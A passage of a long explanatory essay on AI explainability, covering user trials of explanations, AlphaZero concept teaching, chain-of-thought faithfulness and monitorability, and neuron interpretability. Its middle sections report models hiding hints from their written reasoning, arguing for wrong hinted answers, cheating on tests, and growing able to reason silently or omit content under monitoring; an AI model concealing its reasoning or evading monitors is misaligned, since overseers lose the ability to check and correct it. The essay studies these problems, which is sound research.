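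Bansal and colleagues designed their experiment so that people and the model were about equally accurate and could correct each other. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beer or books were favourable, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who got help saw the model's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or a short written argument.

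On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. When highlights explaining the answer were added, accuracy was 88%, and explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, an explanation of the model's answer helped people when the model was right but hurt them when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could easily see the model's mistakes.

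Buijsman blames results like these on the poor quality of current explanations. But Bansal and colleagues also tried explanations that a person had written or selected, and these did not significantly improve accuracy either. This is evidence against Buijsman's view, but it is not decisive, because the human explanations gave good reasons for an answer rather than describing how the model had reached it.

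The researchers also tried showing arguments for a second answer whenever the model was unsure. People then agreed with the model less often on those questions, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Doubting the model could help them only if they could find the right answer themselves.

Clinicians should be better placed to do that. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, ran the trial with the pneumonia heatmaps. They asked 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Each clinician saw some patients without AI, some with a standard model and some with a deliberately biased one. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time:

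| Model | Change without heatmaps | Change with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about two of the 11 points lost with the biased model, which was not a statistically significant difference. The 95% confidence interval ranged from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the trial does not rule out a moderate benefit, but even a 7.2-point gain would not offset the 11-point loss. Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

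*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a similar result with an ordinary model. When 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans, AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement. The review rated only eight studies (15.7%) at low risk of bias. One of those eight was a survey in which 97 clinicians rated heatmaps highly for understandability and trust. Such ratings do not show that heatmaps improve diagnosis, and high trust would be harmful if the model were wrong.

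### Explanations written by language models

Language models usually give reasons with their answers, in fluent prose that is much easier to read than a heatmap. How those reasons affect readers is a separate question from whether they match the model's computation.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions and answers from a fictional AI assistant. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources worked better because they reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased it on right ones, though by less than explanations did. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and a more capable model might do so less often while still getting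 some answers wrong.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested people who could not easily check the answers. They gave high school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, together with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each one they judged correctly. There were 25 people in each of five groups. The paper's accuracy figures imply these rates of acceptance:

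| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is correct, which is a stronger claim than their results support. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points but of wrong ones by only two, or about two judgments out of nearly a hundred. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by five points, which is also small for groups of this size. Presenting arguments for and against was the only format that clearly raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong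 ones. It deserves a larger trial, although people who saw it still accepted almost half of the wrong answers.

The most favourable result comes from a randomised trial with specialists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of its five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the diagnosis with little or no explanation.

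Part of this gain came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it did not. When the researchers compared only the cases where every format was right or every format was wrong, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with the reasoning and 89.6% with the plain diagnosis, which was not a significant difference. They note that this excludes the cases where the format mattered most. In another analysis that adjusted for the quality of the advice, radiologists still did better with the reasoning.

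Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses, roughly the same as when they saw only the diagnosis. When they saw a list of five diagnoses, they followed the top one in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Listing alternatives therefore does not necessarily make people question the first answer, and it may make them think that the right diagnosis must be on the list.

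Spitzer and colleagues believe the reasoning helped because radiologists could check it, but one of their results casts doubt on this. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, radiologists accepted it 91% of the time if the reasoning was also right and 94% if the reasoning contained errors. If they were checking the reasoning, errors should have made them less likely to accept the diagnosis. GPT-4 alone also did better than any of the groups, so pairing it with radiologists did not improve on the model's own performance.

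The older pattern holds only in part. Explanations still make people accept more advice, and non-specialists sometimes accept more wrong advice too. But the radiologists' trial shows that experts can use a written explanation without relying more on the model's errors. The additions that most clearly reduced over-reliance, such as sources, counterarguments and warnings about unusual cases, gave people a reason to doubt a particular answer.

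### The charge of false reassurance

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued that the explanation methods of the time were unlikely to help doctors make decisions about individual patients. They recommended testing medical AI thoroughly, both where it was developed and elsewhere, and warned against requiring explanations for clinical use. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi also worries that people trust a model more when it comes with an explanation, even if the model is less accurate. Babic and colleagues say that added explanations give people "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand the model better, according to Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*.

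Jabbour's trial, published two years after Ghassemi and colleagues' article, supports much of their criticism. The testing they recommend would also have exposed the fault in the trial's biased model, since anyone who compared its accuracy for patients above and below 80 would have found it. But testing works less well for faults nobody has thought to look for, and heatmaps did help DeGrave and colleagues find such faults in their COVID-19 networks. The criticism is much stronger against giving explanations to a busy doctor than against giving them to a researcher with time to follow them up with experiments.

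Orgad and colleagues accept that explanations do not reliably improve people's decisions. They blame this on how researchers judge their methods, since a paper on a new technique can be published without showing that anyone can use it. They propose judging a method by whether it leads people to take useful actions they would not otherwise have taken, and whether it does better than simpler alternatives. They would still allow exploratory research with no immediate use.

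This is a better standard than asking people whether they like an explanation. By this standard, the pneumonia heatmaps failed even though they were informative about the model, and a plain warning about unusual apartments did better than a full view of the weights. But better decisions are not evidence that an explanation is true. If a model is more accurate than its users, a false but persuasive explanation can improve their decisions by getting them to follow the model, as in the example with 100 questions. Researchers therefore still need to test separately whether an explanation is faithful to the model, and to include cases where the model is wrong.

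### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

In the experiments so far, people had the model's answer in front of them when they decided. A harder test is to take the answer away and see whether they have learned anything. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) ran this test with chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human.

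When AlphaZero considers a position, it searches through possible continuations and prefers some to others. The researchers looked for a pattern in its activations that was stronger in the preferred continuation. They represented a concept as a list of numbers *v*, with as many zeros as possible, such that

*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*

Here *z*ₜ⁺ is the network's activations after *t* moves of the preferred continuation, and *z*ₜ⁻ is the activations after *t* moves of a worse one. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results, which measures how strongly the pattern is present.

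To find which of these concepts could be taught, the researchers collected positions that illustrated each one and used them to train an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. They kept a concept only if this version improved on new positions, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because they did not seem new compared with the concepts in human games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts:

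| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which tempted the opponent to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defence around the opponent's king, which let AlphaZero later give up its queen and still come out ahead. After seeing this, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever". On new puzzles for the same concept, the grandmaster's score rose from zero to two out of four.

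The grandmasters saw only positions and AlphaZero's best continuations, without a description of any concept. The researchers admit that their own descriptions may not fully capture the concepts. People, or at least the best chess players in the world, can therefore learn something from a network's internal activity before anyone has put it into words.

The evidence is thin, with only four players and about 100 answers. The researchers note that the first puzzles may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves, though they think players this strong do so anyway. The AI student learned less from random positions in AlphaZero's games than from the chosen ones. The grandmasters had no such comparison, so studying any positions from AlphaZero's games might have produced some of their improvement. An earlier version of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues' *Bridging the Human–AI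 Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes a concept that was not successfully taught, which involved giving up material to gain space. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles for this concept but rejected AlphaZero's move in a later one.

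## Whether a language model's written reasoning explains its answers

AlphaZero produces no text explaining its moves, but many language models now write hundreds or thousands of words of reasoning before they answer a question. This has led to the claim that these models are interpretable enough for many purposes, because anyone who can read the text can see how the model reached its answer.

Many researchers treat a language model's written reasoning as a way to interpret the model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that 244 of 1,000 recent papers on written reasoning did so. The share was higher in some fields where mistakes are dangerous, at 16 of 42 papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems.

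Experiments so far suggest that a language model's written reasoning often reveals something true about what the model is doing, but regularly omits things that changed the answer.

### How a model produces its reasoning

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It runs all the text so far through its layers, calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks one. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process, so everything it has already written is part of the input for what it writes next.

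Writing out intermediate steps helps a language model solve hard problems. The network has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it has to produce a token, and a long calculation may need more. But if the model has written that 5² + 12² = 169, it can start from 169 on the next pass and take the square root.

Developers use reinforcement learning to make models better at written reasoning. The model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever tended to produce right answers. This rewards text that helps the model answer correctly, which need not be a full account of what influenced it. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that statements in the reasoning generally serve a purpose, and that models may leave out some information simply because mentioning it doesn't help.

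The question can also affect the answer without passing through the text. For a question *q*, a piece of reasoning *r* and an answer *a*,

*P*(*a* | *q*) = Σᵣ *P*(*r* | *q*) × *P*(*a* | *q*, *r*)

The first factor is the chance that the model writes this reasoning. The second is the chance that it then gives answer *a*. Since the question *q* appears in both, a detail of the question can change the reasoning the model writes, or the answer it gives after the same reasoning.

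A network also does many things at once within each pass, which a text has to describe in order. Barez and colleagues describe a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. Part of the network had something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and other parts did the addition more directly. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

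### Asking the same question twice

Turpin and colleagues developed the basic test of written reasoning in 2023. As *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains, they compared prompts that differed in only one feature, and looked for features that affected the answer but never appeared in the reasoning. In one version, the right option in the prompt's worked examples was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B when it was wrong, and wrote detailed arguments for it that did not mention the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, according to Barez and colleagues.

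Later studies mostly use hints. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, followed these steps:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong option, for example by claiming that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changed to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

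The disclosure rate is the share of cases from step 3 that pass step 4. If a model answers B without the hint and C with it, the hint probably changed the answer, so reasoning that discusses only the chemistry leaves out a likely cause of the answer.

Anthropic ran this kind of experiment in 2025 on two reasoning models. The disclosure rate was 25% for its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. For more worrying hints, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models were not omitting hints to save space.

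In a further test, Anthropic rewarded a model during training for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The model learned to choose them more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test scenarios it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Instead, it often argued for the wrong answer.

Young's results look better. He tested 12 open-weight models, including several released in late 2025 or early 2026, on 498 questions. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not reliably better. It also depended on the hint:

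| What the hint claimed | Answers changed | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

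The lowest figure may be partly due to chance. Any small change to the prompt can change a model's answer, and some of the new answers will happen to match the hinted option. When Young moved the target option to the top of the list without adding any text, the answer changed to the target in 186 of 5,976 runs. If chance also produced 186 of the changes in the first row of the table, and the reasoning never mentioned the hint in those cases, the disclosure rate among the remaining 464 would be about 50%.

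The disclosure rate measured for DeepSeek R1 depends heavily on the experiment. Anthropic measured 39%, and Young measured 74.8%. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than other models do. Barez and colleagues give its figures as 59% for R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. To explain the difference between his result and Anthropic's, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that he counted acknowledgments more generously, and that the model may have changed.

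Measured disclosure rates depend on the scoring method, even when the texts are identical. In a companion paper, Young (2026) scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways and concluded that disclosure is not an objective property of a model. With the professor hint, the acknowledgment rate was 97.3% under one method and 53.9% under another. The first counted any mention of the professor. The second counted only reasoning that relied on the hint, so it excluded texts that mentioned the professor and then gave a seemingly independent argument for the same answer. Anyone who quotes a disclosure rate should therefore say which hints and scoring rule produced it.

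A user who sees only the final answer learns much less. In a rougher keyword count, Young found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young thinks the models suppress the information, but his prompt told them to select exactly one answer, so many may have had little reason to add anything else.

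### What a missing hint proves

Suppose a model always gives the answer its written reasoning favours. Without a hint, the reasoning favours B eight times out of ten and C twice. With a hint towards C, it favours C seven times out of ten. The hint has raised the chance of C from 20% to 70% entirely by changing the reasoning. If the reasoning never mentions the hint, it counts as unfaithful in the experiment, even though it determined the answer. It fails only to explain why the model wrote that reasoning rather than reasoning that favoured the other answer.

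*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes a similar objection to the hint experiments. Any short text must leave out most of a parallel computation, so a missing hint may show that the explanation is incomplete rather than false. The version published in 2026 supports this with causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a hint's effect passes through the reasoning. A hint can affect the answer through the reasoning even when the text never mentions it. In some models, more than half of the texts that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Models also mentioned hints more often when they were allowed to write more, as much as 90% of the time in some settings.

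This is a fair correction, but an incomplete explanation can still be inadequate for the person who needs it. Suppose a lender uses a language model to assess Ana's application. Her district makes the model more likely to write three paragraphs about her debt, and those paragraphs lead to a refusal. The written reasoning did produce the decision, but it omits the district's influence, which Ana needed to know about.

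Researchers can also edit the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. Barez and colleagues describe a test in which researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning about the square root of 144. The model still answered 12, so it did not need that step. But like other removal tests, this one can miss a step that the model uses if the model has another way to reach the answer.

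*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) got clearer results by inserting statements into models' reasoning, which reliably changed their answers. When asked to explain those answers, the models rarely mentioned the inserted text. Even Qwen3-235B, which mentioned plausible insertions fairly often, mentioned extreme ones only 17.9% of the time. So the reasoning before an answer can be part of its cause, but an explanation requested afterwards is new text and may be invented, as a person's account of her own motives may be.

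### When a model cannot do without the text

A model can follow a hint that the answer is C with almost no reasoning, because it only has to copy a letter. Anthropic acknowledges this limit of testing with hints and suggests that on harder tasks a model may not be able to avoid mentioning its real reasoning.

In an August 2025 study, METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model could use a clue only by reasoning in writing, its written reasoning almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to tell that it was using the clue, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

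The fixed number of layers helps to explain this, because it limits how many steps a model can do in one pass. If a clue gives the answer only through a twenty-step calculation, a model that cannot do twenty steps in one pass has to write down some intermediate results, and a reader can find them in the written reasoning.

Anthropic found that models disclosed their use of hints less often on harder questions, which seems to contradict METR's finding. But the relevant difficulty is how much reasoning the model needs to use the hint, and a simple hint, such as the letter C, is as easy to copy on a quantum chemistry question as on an easier one.

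METR also used written reasoning when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 before release. An AI review of the model's reasoning caught many cases of cheating on the tests and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. This is better evidence that written reasoning is useful in practice than the hint experiments, in which researchers planted the hints they were looking for.

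METR's finding is much more reassuring about complicated behaviour, such as a plan with many stages, than about simple influences. A model can defer to a professor, or treat an applicant from a poor district a little worse, without writing out any reasoning, and a refused applicant or a regulator may care most about influences like these.

### An explanation or a piece of evidence

Much of the disagreement comes from using the same text for different purposes. To serve as a complete explanation, the reasoning has to include everything important that affected the answer. Barez and colleagues require its steps to be logically sound, to have actually influenced the answer, and to leave out no relevant cause. (Soundness is a separate matter from faithfulness as most people would understand it, since an accurate record of a bad argument would be very useful.)

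A model's written reasoning can be useful evidence even if it is incomplete. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, recommends reading it for signs that the model intends to misbehave, alongside other safety methods, while accepting that this will miss some cases. In practice, another AI model often reads the reasoning and actions, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

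How much a reader learns depends on the disclosure rate, and on whether the text mentions the problem. Suppose an improper influence affects 100 of a model's 1,000 answers, and the reasoning wrongly suggests such an influence in 2% of the other 900, which is 18 answers:

| Disclosure rate | Affected, if the text mentions the influence | Affected, if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70 of 88 (80%) | 30 of 912 (3%) |
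| 25% | 25 of 43 (58%) | 75 of 957 (8%) |

Before reading the text, a reader would put the chance at 10%. Finding a mention raises it a great deal, whether the disclosure rate is 70% or 25%. Finding none is fairly reassuring at 70%, but at 25% it only lowers the chance to 8%.

A developer is more likely to detect an influence on a model's answers by reading many of them. If each affected answer has an independent 25% chance of revealing the influence, the chance that at least one of ten does is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. At a rate of 2%, as in Anthropic's test with rewarded hints, the chance is about 18%. Reading more answers also helps less if the model always omits a certain kind of influence, because the answers are then not independent.

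Written reasoning suits a developer looking for faults, or an investigator who wants to know what an AI agent was trying to do when something went wrong. They can follow up a suspicious passage with an experiment, such as removing the hint and running the model again. Written reasoning does not suit a lender that must tell an applicant which factors were "actually applied" to her. The applicant has only one decision and one text, and she cannot tell from the text what it omits.

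Some readers only need an argument they can check, not a complete explanation or evidence about the model. A mathematician can check a proof line by line, and if every step is valid, it doesn't matter how the model found it. Barez and colleagues report a similar view about medicine, that a doctor could use a model's textbook justification to check its diagnosis even if the model might have reached that diagnosis by copying similar cases. They object that this can lead to too much trust when the real process matters, for instance because that process hides a bias. The doctor also has to be able to judge the argument, and unlike a proof, a medical argument can be plausible at every step and still reach the wrong diagnosis.

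### Whether reasoning is becoming less informative

All of these uses assume that models will keep writing their reasoning in words that people can follow. Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that this might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. More of the usual training does not seem to be enough to make reasoning faithful. When Anthropic trained a model to rely more on its reasoning for difficult mathematics and coding problems, disclosure at first rose considerably but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

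In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning. OpenAI found this reassuring because text that a model can't easily shape is better evidence of what it is doing.

By November, OpenAI was less optimistic. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how much models can do without written reasoning and how far they can control what they write in it. Models that predict text better before any further training can also solve more problems without written reasoning, and some changes in network design have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models can increase models' control over their written reasoning. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect, but concludes that models will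 become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

AISI had raised the same concern in May, in a study that drew on 25 expert interviews, and has since tracked the question when testing models before release. AISI's 2 December report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

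The institute gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026)). The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, and mathematics may not be typical of other work. But METR's reassurance applies only to tasks that a model cannot do without writing, and there are now fewer of those. A task found in August 2025 to force models to show their reasoning may no longer do so.

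The institute also found that recent models are better than earlier ones at following instructions about what to leave out of their reasoning, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, and the report has no figures on how often similar omissions happen in ordinary use.

GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is markedly compressed and harder for people to follow, as the Chinese technology site Huxiu reported at the model's release in September (虎嗅网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Astra，称其具备AGI级能力并开启新时代* (2026)). OpenAI said it would not accept the trend toward less readable reasoning indefinitely.

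Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. The measure is mutual information, or how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. If four answers are equally likely, the uncertainty is 2 bits. Reasoning that settles which answer the model will give provides both bits, and irrelevant text provides none.

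They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, in one case through compression, and monitoring improved in all three. On models with undamaged reasoning, it made unsafe responses easier to predict and the text more relevant to the final answer. However, the measure covers only what the model will answer, not everything that led to that answer. Reasoning that argued only from chemistry and ended by choosing C would provide the full 2 bits, even if the model had chosen C because of a hint.

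## Whether the inside of a large model can be read

A language model can leave something out of its written reasoning, but anything that changes its answer has to change its activations first. Researchers can record all these activations, but working out what they represent is hard, and for years most people in the field believed that it could not be done by studying neurons one at a time. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped to establish that belief, published an essay arguing that it was wrong. Other researchers are still debating how much of the essay is right.

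### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. In a well-known example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, from October 2023, describes a neuron in a small language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A researcher who saw that neuron fire would learn very little about what the model was doing.

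Anthropic (2022) had already reported that neurons with one clear meaning seemed rare in large language models. The leading explanation was superposition. A concept need not have a neuron of its own, because it can correspond to a combination of activations across several neurons. Suppose two neurons have to store three concepts:

| Concept present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
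| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a concept, an analyst multiplies the two activations by the numbers in that concept's row and adds the results. If only A is present, this gives 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C, so ignoring negative results leaves only A. The same method works when only B or only C is present. But one neuron alone can be ambiguous, since an activation of −0.5 in neuron 1 could mean either B or C.

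The arrangement breaks down when concepts occur together. If B and C are both present, the activations add up to −1 and 0, and each concept shows up at only half strength. If all three are present, the activations cancel out and nothing shows up. This matters less if most concepts are rare. Few passages, for example, contain both Korean text and web requests. Concepts also overlap less in large networks. If each concept corresponds to a random combination of 10,000 neurons, two concepts typically overlap by only about 1% (one divided by the square root of 10,000). A network of that size could therefore store far more than 10,000 concepts with a little interference.

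Polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one concept, don't prove that a model uses superposition, which means representing more concepts than it has neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* treats the two as separate. Suppose a model has two neurons and represents two concepts. Concept A sets both neurons to 1, while concept B sets the first to 1 and the second to −1. Both neurons respond to both concepts, even though there are enough neurons to represent the concepts without overlap. Researchers who find polysemantic neurons therefore still have to find out why those neurons respond to several concepts.

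### What sparse autoencoders added

If a network does store its concepts in overlapping combinations, an analyst has to find the combinations before she can read anything. A sparse autoencoder does this by turning a layer's activations *x* into a much longer list of numbers *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, most of which are zero. It then rebuilds the activations as

*x̂* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

where each *d* is a fixed pattern of activations, ideally one that stands for a single concept. Training adjusts the autoencoder to minimise

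‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ|*f*ᵢ|

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises using many patterns at once. In the two-neuron example, a perfect autoencoder would have three patterns, one for each row of the table. Raising λ makes the list easier to read but the rebuilt activations less accurate.

The drop in accuracy can be large. A language model's loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that when researchers replaced the activations at one point in a model with a leading autoencoder's version of them, the model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying a circuit requires autoencoders at several layers,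 which could make this worse. Leo Gao largely agreed. Neel Nanda also thought the point was true, though he said the conversion from loss to computing power was hard to do precisely.

An imperfect copy of a model might still be useful, so in 2025 several groups compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on practical tasks. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues, including Nanda, used 113 datasets to test how well the methods detect properties of text from a model's activations. They included conditions where they expected autoencoders to help, such as very few examples or wrong labels. Autoencoders did better on some datasets but had no consistent advantage over ordinary probes.

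Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025 that simple linear probes detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did, especially requests unlike those in the training data. The result contributed to the team's decision to give sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues at Stanford tested ways to make a model write about a chosen concept. Asking for it in the prompt worked best, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive at this or at detecting concepts.

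These results count against using autoencoders when a researcher already knows what to look for. Unlike a probe, though, an autoencoder needs no labelled examples and can suggest things that nobody thought to label. Vetter and colleagues used autoencoders this way to find patterns behind emergent misalignment. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* still called them a valuable tool and introduced a new version. The suggestions need checking, however, because autoencoders can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out.

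### The claim that networks are already clean

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the original examples of superposition and can study a network's own neurons after all. Cammarata studied InceptionV1 while at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in the idea that people can read large models. But the essay also withdraws evidence that Cammarata himself had published.

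Cammarata first corrects his account of the neuron for cats and cars, which he now thinks responded to a V shape they share, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of MIT Technology Review's report. He also corrects a claim about a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019. A neuron for cars seemed to pass its signal into several neurons for dogs, and they concluded that the network was storing information about the car there for later layers to recover. Cammarata has since found that no later part of the network reads that combination. He knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

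He also retrained InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no neurons that were easy to interpret. He kept the network's size and training data the same but added ordinary design improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. In the retrained network, between 99% and 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The results are his best evidence against superposition as an explanation for InceptionV1. If networks put unrelated concepts in the same neuron when they have too few neurons, the small versions should have had more mixed neurons. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for cars, while a larger one had separate neurons for many kinds of car.

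The experiment shows that an image classifier can work well without unreadable neurons. It supports the essay's title less strongly, because only the improved network is clean. The original design still produces messy late layers when Cammarata retrains it, though he found that even its least readable neurons grew into neighbouring concepts rather than arbitrary ones. A language model also must handle far more kinds of material than an image classifier.

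For language models, Cammarata starts from two discouraging results from 2023. In Anthropic's study of a one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on the rubric used, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Cammarata estimates that Qwen3-32B, a more recent open-weight model, is very different. Its neurons can have positive or negative outputs, and each sign can affect the model differently, so he counts the two "poles" of a neuron separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, and another 7% or so had two related jobs. He did not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

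The 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, because the models, the tools and the definition of success all changed between them. The 90% figure also counts poles, which makes it higher than a count of neurons would be. If a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) would have one main job for each sign, and the two jobs might be unrelated.

The figure also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata explains most of the apparent mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns during training to detect new things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had unrelated jobs, but watching it develop is good evidence that they are related. Still, a determined reader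 could find a connection between almost any two topics after the fact.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and its percentages preliminary. The percentages change with the threshold for ignoring weak activations, which bring in looser associations. One neuron for the Titanic seemed to have an unrelated function until he noticed that it often fired when the next word was "boat", a pattern his software had missed because it checked only the preceding text. This makes the neuron easier to understand, but it also means that people have to revise the description after seeing where it failed. A better test is to write the description first and then check whether it predicts when the neuron fires.

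### What the companion paper measured

Goodfire published such tests on 10 November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, many of the neurons are in separate groups called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few experts.

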